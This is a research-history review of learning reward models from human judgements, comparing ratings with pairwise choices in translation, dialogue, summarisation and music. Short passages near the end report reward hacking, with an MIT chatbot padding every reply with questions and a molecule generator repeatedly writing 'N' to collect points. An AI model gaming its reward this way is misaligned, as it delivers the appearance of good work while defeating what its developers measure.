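For ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. Alpha is 1 if raters agree completely and 0 if two ratings of the same translation differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random. Unlike the kappa in the eBay study, alpha treats a small difference between ratings as a smaller disagreement than a large one. For the choices, the team used a version of alpha for ordered categories.

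Suppose a lenient rater and a harsh one judge the same three translations.

| Translation | Lenient rater | Harsh rater | Lenient, standardised | Harsh, standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The two raters put the translations in the same order, but their ratings differ by two points on each one, so $D_o$ is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0. Standardising subtracts each rater's average from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation, which is 1 here. The two raters then agree perfectly, and alpha rises to 1.

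The table gives the results for the real raters. The last row comes from the thesis, in which Kreutzer converted the ratings into choices by assuming that a rater prefers the translation with the higher rating.

| Judgement | Agreement between raters | Raters' agreement with themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 0.2308 | 0.4014 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.2820 | 0.4014 |
| Choices | 0.2385 | 0.5085 |
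| Choices inferred from ratings | 0.2569 | 0.2800 |

Raters agreed with each other almost equally whether they rated translations or chose between pairs. Standardising the ratings significantly improved agreement, but the resulting lead over pairwise choices was not significant. Students who chose between pairs agreed with themselves more often, but with so few raters this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). All the agreement values are low, though Kreutzer notes that they are within the usual range for judgements of translations.

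Standardising corrects for differences in raters' severity, which don't affect choices between two translations. The harsh and the lenient rater in the example would both choose the first translation over the second. Raters who choose can still differ in other ways, such as how readily they answer "no preference", and Kreutzer and colleagues saw no way to standardise that.

The students found choosing slightly easier than rating, with average scores of 5.69 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Those rating had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, and those choosing struggled when the translations were similar or equally bad. One pair differed mainly in whether pension plans offered people "something" or "anything" between two and 59 funds, and the students split eight to six over which was better.

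Raters had trouble judging translations that omitted part of the source. One system translated only the first of two sentences. Its output, "Find out how you would survive", is good English, and the ratings for it varied widely. Readers are more likely to notice an omission when they see a complete translation next to the shortened one.

### Two reward models

The team trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the choices. Both use the same kind of neural network, which reads the source and the translation and produces a single number. The rating-based model minimises the squared error of its predictions:

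$$L_{\mathrm{ratings}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \hat{r}(x_i, y_i)\right)^2$$

The target $r_i$ is the average of a translation's standardised ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the target is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.5, the squared error is 0.04.

A choice doesn't supply a target number. The team therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, as Christiano's team had for games and robots. With whole translations in place of video clips, the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

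$$\hat{P}(y^1 \succ y^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\hat{r}(y^1) - \hat{r}(y^2)\right]\right)}$$

With equal rewards, each translation has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better one a 73 per cent chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training fits these probabilities to the raters' choices:

$$L_{\mathrm{choices}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[q_i^1 \log \hat{P}(y_i^1 \succ y_i^2) + q_i^2 \log \hat{P}(y_i^2 \succ y_i^1)\right]$$

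Here $q_i^1$ and $q_i^2$ are the shares of raters who preferred the first and second translations. If three quarters preferred the first and the rest preferred the second, the loss for the pair is 0.69 when the model gives both the same reward and 0.56 when it gives the first a reward higher by 1. The loss rises to 0.80 when the difference is 3, because the model is then too confident. It is lowest when the difference is about 1.1. "No preference" answers count towards neither share, so a pair that every rater considers equal has no effect on the model.

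Eight hundred translations are too few to train such a network, so the team added 90,000 more as auxiliary data. They took 10,000 sentences of general text, had the translation system produce nine candidates for each, and scored these by BLEU against reference translations. Each training batch came from the auxiliary data with probability 0.8 and otherwise from the human judgements.

To test the reward models, the team compared their scores with TER on 1,314 other translations. A lower TER means a better translation, so a perfect reward model would have a rank correlation of −1. The rating-based model reached −0.2193 and the choice-based model −0.1310. When the team replaced the human judgements of the 800 translations with simulated ones, the correlations were −0.2571 and −0.1307. All four correlations are weak, which the team attributes to overfitting on a small collection.

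Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that ratings are more useful than choices for estimating translation quality, but their comparison put the choice-based model at a disadvantage. The correlation test ranks translations of different sentences together, while the Bradley–Terry loss only compares translations of the same sentence. If the model adds 5 to its rewards for every translation of one German sentence, the loss stays the same, but the correlation could change. Ratings avoid this problem because they place all translations on one scale.

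A possible remedy is to compare replies to different prompts. In experiments on replies from language models, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that this produced better reward models than comparing replies to the same prompt. One reason may be that replies to different prompts are more varied.

The auxiliary data put the choice-based model at a second disadvantage. To simulate preferences, the team used BLEU scores between 0 and 1 as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. Even with the largest possible gap of 1, the simulated rater prefers a perfect translation to a worthless one only 73 per cent of the time. With more typical scores of 0.4 and 0.3, the preference is about 52 to 48. Four out of five training batches for the choice-based model consisted of such nearly random preferences, although the human raters were unanimous about some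 pairs. The study therefore shows that ratings worked better in this set-up, but it is weaker evidence about ratings and choices in general.

### Many raters for each translation

The team also tried training the reward models only on judgments from the most consistent participants. Keeping 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 choosers raised alpha considerably in both groups. The rating-based reward model improved a little, but the choice-based one became slightly worse.

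The small effect makes sense because the reward models learned from averages over all the raters, which can be reliable even if single raters often disagree. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ raters as

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

Applied to the study's figures, it gives the values in the fourth column.

| Judgements used | Raters | Alpha | Estimated reliability of the average | Reward model's correlation with TER |
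| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, all raters | 16 | 0.2820 | 0.86 | −0.2193 |
| Ratings, most consistent raters | 8 | 0.5059 | 0.89 | −0.2341 |
| Choices, all raters | 14 | 0.2385 | 0.81 | −0.1310 |
| Choices, most consistent raters | 5 | 0.3912 | 0.76 | −0.1255 |

Dropping half the raters nearly doubled alpha but hardly changed the reliability of the average, because the average then came from fewer people. For the choices, losing nine raters lowered reliability more than the gain in consistency raised it. The formula is only approximate here, but the estimates change in the same direction as the reward models' correlations.

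The study's claim to have learned from very little feedback needs qualifying. Kreutzer and colleagues' 2020 overview of offline learning describes a reward model trained on "only a few hundred cardinal user judgments". That is roughly the number of translations, but each one seems to have had 16 ratings. At eBay, about two thirds of the titles had only one rating. The contrast between the two studies may therefore owe as much to the number of raters per translation as to the raters' care or skill.

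### Training the translation system

In the third step, the team took a system trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text and tried to adapt it to TED talks. The system sampled five translations of each German sentence, the reward model scored them, and the REINFORCE rule made high-scoring translations more likely. The team subtracted a running average of the rewards from each reward as a baseline.

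They also made the sampling less random, to keep the system from producing translations that the reward model hadn't been trained to score. They used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 then have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. This keeps the samples close to the system's current most likely outputs, but unlike OpenAI's KL penalty, it doesn't stop the system's probabilities from drifting over many updates.

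For comparison, the team trained directly on the logged judgements of the 800 translations, using the reweighted objective from the earlier work on logs. The table gives BLEU on 6,750 test sentences. In the simulated column, BLEU-like scores replace the students' judgements.

| Source of the reward | Human judgements | Simulated judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
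| Logged ratings, no reward model | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Choice-based reward model | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Rating-based reward model | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Exact score for every sampled translation | – | 32.5 |

Training with the rating-based reward model improved the score by 1.1 points, more than twice the gain from training directly on the logged ratings. This supports the use of a reward model in RLHF. Using ratings from only the most consistent raters again gave 28.1.

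The gain from human ratings was only about 15 per cent of the gain from training on 153,000 TED sentences with reference translations, which raised BLEU to 34.3. Training with unlimited exact scores achieved about 75 per cent of that gain. Human and simulated judgements of the 800 translations led to nearly identical results, which suggests that the students' disagreements were less of an obstacle than the reward model's weak predictions.

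### How much the human ratings contributed

The auxiliary data makes it hard to attribute the improvement to human ratings. Four fifths of the reward model's training batches contained BLEU scores computed against references, and BLEU was also the final test. According to Kreutzer, the auxiliary data kept the reward model "aligned with BLEU evaluation", unlike the reward model at eBay. A reward model trained only on the 90,000 auxiliary examples might also have improved BLEU on TED talks.

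A run without human ratings would have settled this, but neither the paper, its appendix nor the thesis reports one. The team had repeated the training with shuffled ratings at eBay, but did not do so here. For the choice-based model, human and simulated choices gave almost the same correlation with TER and the same BLEU score. This could mean that the human judgements had little influence, or that the students' choices were as informative as the simulated ones.

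There is some reason to think the ratings did matter. Because there were so few rated translations, the model was trained on each one more than 20 times as often as on each auxiliary example. They were also the only examples from TED talks. The 1.1 points are therefore best understood as the combined effect of human ratings and reference-based scores, in unknown proportions.

Training directly on the logged ratings gained 0.5 points without the auxiliary data, but the ratings may not have caused this gain. Half of the logged translations came from the stronger system, which had already trained on TED references. The weaker system could improve by imitating these translations whatever their ratings, much as the eBay system had improved by copying the production system. Developers without reference translations wouldn't have this stronger system. The team also used reference translations to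 select the 400 pairs and to decide when to stop training.

The team evaluated the final systems with BLEU, METEOR and BEER, automatic measures that compare a translation with a reference. They didn't ask the students or anyone else whether the new translations were better. They also compared the reward models with TER, another reference-based measure, but didn't test how well the models predicted new human ratings. If the students liked free translations that differed from the reference, a reward model that learned this would have scored worse.

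### Ratings against preferences

A year later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI took a different view of ratings. They explain in a footnote that people in their early experiments struggled to make consistent, fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number. They also found comparisons almost as useful as absolute scores in synthetic tasks. They give no figures for the human experiments, and fine-grained scores are harder to give than ratings on a five-level scale, so the footnote doesn't directly contradict the Heidelberg results.

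In 2020 Kreutzer and colleagues criticised earlier work, including OpenAI's 2019 paper, for recommending pairwise preferences for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating how reliable they were. This is too harsh on the OpenAI paper, which reports how often its labellers agreed, though OpenAI had not published a comparison of pairwise preferences with ratings.

The overview also goes further than the 2018 study by calling the common assumption that comparisons are easier to judge false for machine translation. It cites an alpha of 0.51 for ratings against 0.39 for choices, but those figures cover only the most consistent raters. When the team dropped the translations that caused most disagreement, choices were more reliable, at 0.3519 against 0.3236 for ratings. With all raters and translations included, the difference was not significant, and the students had found choosing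 easier. The 2018 study's conclusion that the two are about equally reliable fits the evidence better.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) later found very similar figures for professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, choosing the better of two, and marking errors in two side by side. The team then calculated alpha for the translators' agreement on which translation came out better.

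| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark errors in one translation | 0.2178 | 0.2345 |
| Choose between two | 0.2380 | 0.2402 |
| Mark errors in two side by side | 0.2510 | 0.3594 |

Choosing the better of two translations improved agreement only slightly over judging them separately. Marking errors side by side helped more, especially for German. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27 per cent of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67 per cent when they saw them together. This suggests that the benefit comes largely from seeing both translations, though simply choosing between them provides little of it. Choosing did, however, cost an estimated third less than marking errors in single translations.

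Outside translation, the advantage of choices over scores can be clearer. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares experts' aesthetic judgements in both formats. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 for choices, and between 0.71 and 0.87 for scores. Some experts scored much more harshly than others, with averages ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. But rank correlations ignore constant differences in severity, so standardising the scores would not remove the advantage of choices. When choosing, the experts also differed in how often they declared ties, from never to 26 per cent of the time.

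What people judge can matter far more than the format of the judgement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reported an alpha of 0.118 for choices of the more persuasive of two arguments, while *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reported 0.59 for choices between replies to people with dementia. The strength of a preference matters as well. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and favoured the same reply 68 per cent of the time. This rose to 74 per cent when they had first called one reply much better, and fell to 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

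People may also contradict themselves when they switch between rating and ranking. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports such inconsistencies in 500 human comparisons. Ratings led to a tie in 41 per cent of cases and direct rankings in 31 per cent. A direct ranking can show a difference too small to change a score on a five-point scale.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) tested how this affects reward models. To collect both kinds of judgement on the same responses, they had annotators rate two responses to a prompt and then say which was better and by how much. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5 per cent still had a consistent winner. The team trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

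| Training | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Choices, Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength, Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings did better than models trained on plain choices, even though the test consists of choices. When training also used the strength of each preference, the difference nearly vanished, and the combination did best. This comparison is fairer than the 2018 one because both kinds of model learned from the same responses and neither used auxiliary BLEU scores. However, the margins are small, and the ratings annotators had just given two responses probably influenced their choice between them.

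Developers can also collect ratings and turn them into comparisons for training. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) paired already-rated translations of the same sentence and trained a reward model with a Bradley–Terry loss that requires a larger gap in reward where the ratings differ more. They started from the same pretrained network as COMET-22, a well-known measure that predicts ratings directly. Their version ranked translation systems correctly in 85.8 per cent of comparisons, against 82.8 for COMET-22, and individual translations in 55.4 per cent, against 54.5.

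Tan and Monz found that the Bradley–Terry loss beat regression on translation, the reverse of the Heidelberg result. They had far more data and didn't need to mix in simulated preferences. But they had to penalise extreme rewards, because the loss depends only on differences between rewards and so let the rewards grow without limit. Wang and colleagues got disappointing results in early experiments when they converted ratings into preferences.

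Some weaknesses the Heidelberg group saw in pairwise choices now have partial remedies. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a correction for unreliable annotators. The method estimates the true preference for each pair, then uses those estimates to calculate how often each annotator gives each answer when a given preference is true. It uses these error rates to improve the estimated preferences, and repeats the process. This can correct for an annotator who answers "no preference" too readily, as standardising ratings was meant to correct for harsh and lenient raters. It requires several annotators to judge the same pairs, as they did in Heidelberg.

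Choices may also have a disadvantage when language models replace human judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), models that compared two responses were more easily swayed by an assertive, long-winded or flattering style than models that scored each response separately. The experiments tested models, so they don't show that people would be misled in the same way.

Neither ratings nor comparisons are better in general, so OpenAI's use of comparisons was not a decisive advance over the Heidelberg ratings. The Heidelberg team had already trained reward models on both kinds of judgement and used each model to train a translation system, which matters more for the question of who came first.

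## Reward models learned from people in other dialogue and summarisation research

By May 2016, a group at the University of Cambridge had fitted a reward model to people's judgements and trained a language system on its predictions. This was before the Heidelberg researchers did the same, and a year before Christiano's team published its work on games and robots. Researchers in Montreal and Darmstadt later used learned rewards to train a chatbot and programs that summarise news. Most of these policies selected from a short list of dialogue moves, a set of candidate replies or the sentences of a news article, rather than writing their own text.

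Learning to select from a fixed set of moves is much easier than learning to write text. A policy with 20 moves that holds 500 conversations of five turns each makes 2,500 choices, enough to try every move 125 times. A model that writes with a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces has more than $10^{89}$ possible outputs of 20 pieces, so it can only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

Selection also limits the damage from a faulty reward model. Suppose a reward model scores one text in a million far too highly. A list of 20 sensible replies will almost never include such a text, but a policy that writes freely can produce an enormous number of them, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards them because they have the highest predicted reward. The drawback of selection is that the output can be no better than the best option on the list.

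### Restaurant advice by telephone

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that gave callers information on about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. Its policy chose among 20 types of action, such as asking what food they wanted or confirming the part of town. Templates turned the chosen action into a sentence.

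Paid callers carried out a set task and then answered the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" A successful call earned 20 points, minus one for each turn. Success in six turns was therefore worth 14 points, and failure in six turns −6. The answers were unreliable because callers forgot parts of the task or paid too little attention, and real customers often won't stay on the line to give a rating. The team therefore trained a model of success alongside the policy:

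1. After each call, a neural network condenses the conversation into 64 numbers.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that judges a new case by its similarity to known ones, estimates the probability that the call succeeded. If it has few similar cases to go on, the estimate stays near 0.5.
3. If the estimate is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks the caller and adds the answer to the known cases. Otherwise it relies on the estimate.
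4. The policy learns from the result before the next call.

The Gaussian process also allows for noise, so a single answer that contradicts many similar calls has little influence.

Su and colleagues trained three policies on 850 calls each and needed only about 150 ratings per policy. In the first 500 calls, these policies did about as well as ones trained on every caller's answer. In the remaining 350, callers reported success 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent for the policies that used every answer. They attribute the improvement to the allowance for noise.

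The reward model predicted success too often. In the 2,096 calls where it relied on its own estimate, callers reported 204 failures, and it identified only about half of them. It was right 95 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicted success would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The policy still worked well, perhaps because it chose from 20 sensible actions and so had few ways to exploit the errors.

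The Cambridge system had all three steps of RLHF, and it kept collecting new judgements while the policy changed, as Christiano's team later recommended. But its reward model estimated whether a caller had got the right information, and its policy did not generate sentences.

### Candidate replies in an Alexa Prize chatbot

A year later, a team at the University of Montreal applied learned rewards to open-ended conversation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes their entry for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that can talk about popular topics. The chatbot had 22 response models. Some filled in templates, some searched for existing text and some generated new replies. A policy then chose one of the candidate responses. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "bye doggie", "Hurrah! Two is a good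 number of rabbits" and a fact about male rabbits.

The team had crowd workers read part of a conversation and rate how appropriate each of four candidate replies was on a five-point scale, which produced 199,678 ratings. Alexa users could also score an entire conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended.

The team fitted one model to the crowd ratings and another to users' scores. The predicted crowd ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the real ones. The model of users' scores was trained on only 4,340 conversations and reached a rank correlation of 0.19. A user's score could depend on a single misunderstanding, speech-recognition errors or whether the user was a child.

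Serban and colleagues then tested six ways of choosing replies in conversations with real users. One was a hand-written rule that preferred answers from a question-answering service and otherwise used a template-based chatbot. The most elaborate method, Q-learning, estimated the long-term value of each choice in simulated conversations. The simulator drew on recorded dialogues, predicted how a user would react to each reply, and gave a reward based on the predicted crowd rating. The table shows the average user scores.

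| Selection policy | Learned from | First test | Second test | Third test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rule | – | 2.86 | – | – |
| Supervised | Crowd ratings | 2.80 | – | – |
| Supervised, further trained | Predicted user scores | 2.74 | – | – |
| REINFORCE | User scores | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| REINFORCE | Predicted user scores | 2.84 | – | – |
| Q-learning | Predicted crowd ratings | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

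The two policies trained on predicted user scores did no better than the hand-written rule, as one might expect with such a weak reward model. Q-learning did significantly better than every other policy in the first test, which had about 200 users per policy, but the team used a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach. In the later tests, Q-learning was behind REINFORCE once and ahead once, and neither difference was significant. The team suggests that the users had changed because the school holidays were ending. The first result may also have been partly luck, and the later tests cannot confirm an improvement over the hand-written rule because they left it out.

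Selection also had limits. On a test set of crowd ratings, 46 per cent of the replies the supervised policy chose were "poor" or "very poor", although choosing at random did much worse. The ratings were also flawed, because workers gave high marks to bland replies that fit almost any conversation. That is reasonable when judging a single turn but makes for a tedious chatbot, so the team lowered many of these ratings by hand before training.

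Yi and colleagues came closer to OpenAI's method in a 2019 dialogue paper. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Yi's team learned rewards from people and used them to fine-tune dialogue models, but smoothed the rewards to allow supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

### Feedback in words

Chatbot users can say what was wrong with a reply as well as score it, and two of the dialogue projects used such comments without learning a reward model. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), a team at Facebook trained a bot to answer questions about films by choosing from a list of candidates. Crowd workers asked the questions and commented on the answers. When the bot gave "fantasy" as the writer of *Coraline*, a worker replied that this was a genre and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman.

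The team tried two ways of learning from such exchanges. In reward-based imitation, the bot trains only on rewarded answers, treating them as correct, much like the Heidelberg baseline that retrained a map parser on fully approved queries. In forward prediction, the bot learns to predict the comment that followed its answer. To predict that someone will object to "fantasy", it has to learn something about what a correct answer looks like.

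The bot first learned from 1,000 questions with known answers, and the workers then commented on its answers to 10,000 more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to about 8,000 test questions.

| Training | No rewards | Reward for every correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-based imitation | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Forward prediction | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Both | 43.1 | 44.1 |

Combining the workers' comments with the 1,000 known answers raised accuracy by almost ten points, and adding rewards raised it by only one more. Li and colleagues assigned these rewards from an answer key, so they were not human judgements. The workers had seen the correct answers and sometimes included one in a comment, so the feedback often contained more information than an ordinary user could give. The experiment with people covered one round of feedback and did not use REINFORCE, which had performed about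 as well as reward-based imitation in the team's simulations.

In those simulations, as a bot trained by forward prediction improved, it saw too few negative comments to learn from. In one run its accuracy fell from 100 to 30 per cent, recovered, then collapsed again. Making the bot try some random answers, or balancing positive and negative comments in training, largely solved the problem.

Ziegler and colleagues describe a 2019 chatbot by Hancock and colleagues that asked people what it should have said instead and then continued supervised training. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the chatbot also created new training examples from conversations that were going well. A user who writes a better reply gives full-information feedback, which removes the need for a reward model but takes more effort than giving a score.

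### Preferences for one topic at a time

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), at the Technical University of Darmstadt, started from the Heidelberg method of training directly on comparisons. They objected that it uses each comparison for one update and then discards it. Their method, *APRIL*, first fits a model to all the comparisons, then trains the policy on that model's predictions.

The task was to build a 100-word summary of about ten news articles on one topic by selecting sentences from them. The system first shows a user pairs of summaries, concentrating on those whose quality is most uncertain, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the user's choices. Because ten comparisons provide little information on their own, it combines this model with a standard formula that rewards coverage and penalises repetition. It then trains a policy for 5,000 rounds to add sentences to a draft. The policy's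 reward is the finished summary's position in the learned ranking, so a summary ranked above nine tenths of the alternatives receives 0.9.

Gao and colleagues simulated the comparisons with ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries. ROUGE counts how many of a reference summary's word sequences also appear in the system's summary. The table below compares the two methods on one collection of 50 topics. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and scores run from 0 to 100.

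| Simulated user | Comparisons per topic | Heidelberg method | With a learned ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Perfectly consistent | 10 | 37.8 | 41.0 |
| Perfectly consistent | 100 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Very inconsistent | 10 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| Very inconsistent | 100 | 38.1 | 39.1 |

Ten comparisons with the learned ranking led to higher scores than 100 with the Heidelberg method, even when the simulated user was very inconsistent. This is good evidence for learning a reward model first. But the Heidelberg method was designed to learn from hundreds of thousands of judgements, so a test with 100 or fewer puts it at a disadvantage. The test also used ROUGE both to generate the training preferences and to score the results.

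Seven people then compared the two methods' summaries of three topics, after each method had been trained on ten simulated comparisons. All seven preferred the summaries from the learned ranking on every topic. The systems did not learn from these readers' judgements. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) followed this up in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* with experiments on real users, and reported that people could easily give reliable preferences between summaries.

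In both papers, the ranking learned for articles about one event does not carry over to the next, so the user has to start again with every topic. This kind of reward model is therefore a tool for a single reader rather than a general measure of summary quality.

### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

Gao and Meyer also co-wrote *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm et al., 2019), which removed this limitation by learning one reward model that works for any news article. It appeared in the same month as OpenAI's paper, and Ziegler's team calls it concurrent work. Böhm and colleagues describe their ratings as a form of bandit feedback, citing the Heidelberg group's 2017 paper.

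They used an existing collection of ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Each article had four summaries from automatic systems and one reference summary written by a person. Five crowd workers had rated each summary's overall quality on a three-point scale, giving about 12,500 ratings. The team averaged the five ratings of each summary.

The reward model takes an article and a summary and represents both using BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. A small network trained on the ratings turns these representations into a single score. The team kept BERT fixed because 2,500 summaries were too few to adjust it. They tried training the network to predict the average rating, using squared error, and also tried the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of summaries of the same article, with the higher-rated one as the winner.

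The next table compares the learned rewards with ROUGE and with the best of the other automatic measures. A summary counts as good if its average rating is at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ranks in the top two of its group of five summaries.

| Measure | Needs a reference | Rank correlation with ratings | Share of its good picks that were good | Share of good summaries it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
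| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | Yes | 0.259 | 41% | 44% |
| Best other automatic measure | Yes | 0.329 | 42% | 46% |
| Best learned reward without BERT | No | 0.396 | 50% | 55% |
| BERT, trained on ratings | No | 0.487 | 54% | 60% |
| BERT, trained on pairs | No | 0.505 | 56% | 61% |

The best learned reward agreed with the raters much more closely than ROUGE did, and it didn't need a reference summary. The comparison may be slightly unfair to ROUGE, because one of the five summaries is the reference itself, which gets a perfect ROUGE score whatever the raters thought of it. This lowers ROUGE's correlation with the ratings if the raters often preferred one of the automatic summaries. The learned reward was still wrong for 44 per cent of the summaries it picked as good.

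Much of the improvement seems to have come from pretraining. With the same kind of scoring network but simpler ways of representing the text, the correlation was at most 0.354. But BERT did worse than the simpler representations in a second design, which scored summaries by how closely their sentences matched the article and one another.

Training on pairs gave a higher rank correlation than training on ratings in all six combinations of network and text representation. The Heidelberg study had found the opposite, but it did not compare the two methods on equal terms. Here both methods used the same ratings, so the difference must come from the training method.

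### How readers judged the trained summarisers

Böhm and colleagues used the learned reward to train two summarisers and asked people to rate the results from 1 to 3. The first selects sentences and leaves them unchanged. The team compared it with two sentence selectors trained on ROUGE, Refresh and the selector from a 2018 system by Chen and Bansal. The second summariser was Chen and Bansal's full system, in which another network rewords the selected sentences. The team trained that system's selector once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward. The last column shows ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

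| Readers and articles | System | Reward | Average rating | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 readers, 30 articles | Darmstadt selector | Learned | 2.52 | 36.5 |
| 5 readers, 30 articles | Refresh | ROUGE | 2.27 | 36.6 |
| 5 readers, 30 articles | Chen and Bansal's selector | ROUGE | 1.66 | 37.8 |
| 3 readers, 20 articles | Chen and Bansal's full system | Learned | 2.20 | 37.5 |
| 3 readers, 20 articles | Chen and Bansal's full system | ROUGE | 1.75 | 38.5 |

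In both experiments, readers gave the lowest ratings to the systems with the highest ROUGE scores. The Heidelberg study of ratings and preferences included no such evaluation by readers.

The first experiment can't show how much the learned reward contributed, because the three systems used different algorithms. The team also gave its own selector a bonus of 0.5 for each sentence it chose from the first three in an article. News articles usually put the main facts first, so the bonus alone may have produced good summaries. The paper does not report a run with the bonus but without the learned reward.

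The second experiment is more convincing because it compares two rewards for the same system. Summaries from the version trained on the learned reward got the higher rating for 75 per cent of the articles, against 15 per cent for the version trained on ROUGE, and the difference in average rating is statistically significant (p = 0.0057). Part of the reason was that six of the 20 ROUGE-trained summaries repeated themselves, compared with two from the learned-reward version. The sample is small, and the team also made the learned-reward version stop adding sentences at 1.2 times the length of the reference, to match the length of the original system's summaries.

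Because of that stopping rule, the full system still needed references, although the reward model did not. The network that reworded the sentences also needed them, since it had learned from references in the usual supervised way. The learned reward could change which sentences the system chose, but it had no influence on this network and so could not improve the rewording. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather had turned up late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

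Böhm and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from people could also be used for translation and dialogue. The Heidelberg group had already tried this in translation the year before, with a policy that generated every word of its output.

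## MIT chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Researchers at MIT trained chatbots that wrote their replies word by word, using a reward based mostly on how users reacted in conversation. The reward included points for asking questions. In July 2019, Jaques and colleagues described a bot trained only to raise this reward. It answered the greeting "hey, what's up?" with a reply that began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". It asked a question in every turn and made every reply the maximum length of 30 tokens. When the user thanked it, it gave almost the same reply again.

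The bot had started as a model that wrote fairly ordinary English, but the reward did not measure whether its sentences made sense. The team therefore penalised the bot for departing from the original model, a method that Natasha Jaques had first tried on music.

### The first use of the penalty, on melodies and molecules

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63 per cent of its notes were part of excessive repetitions. The team, most of whom worked at Google Brain, wrote a reward based on a composition textbook. The reward gave points for things like staying in key and repeating short motifs, and took away 100 points each time the network repeated a note too often.

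The team knew that these rules were incomplete, since a melody can obey all of them and still sound bad. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for moving away from it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows when the new model often produces outputs to which the original gave a low probability.

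Control theorists had already studied combining rewards with such a penalty, an approach called KL control. According to Jaques and colleagues, nobody had used it to improve a pretrained neural network. Earlier researchers had also applied reinforcement learning to pretrained text models, but the new training could overwrite what those models had learned.

With the rules and the penalty together, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and the share of notes in motifs rose from 6 per cent to about 70 per cent or more. For comparison, the team trained a network on the rules alone. That network lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs. The original network would have given the notes it chose an average probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random from the 38 options.

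In 192 comparisons, listeners clearly preferred the new melodies to those of the original network. They did not hear melodies from a network trained on the rules alone, so the test supports combining the rules with the penalty but cannot show how much the penalty contributed.

A second experiment, on drug-like molecules written as strings of letters, showed a limit of the method. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent, but a score for resemblance to real drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The network had also learned to collect rewards by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N", or by writing long chains of carbon atoms, which drew only a small penalty because carbon is very common in real molecules. The team stopped both by adding special rules.

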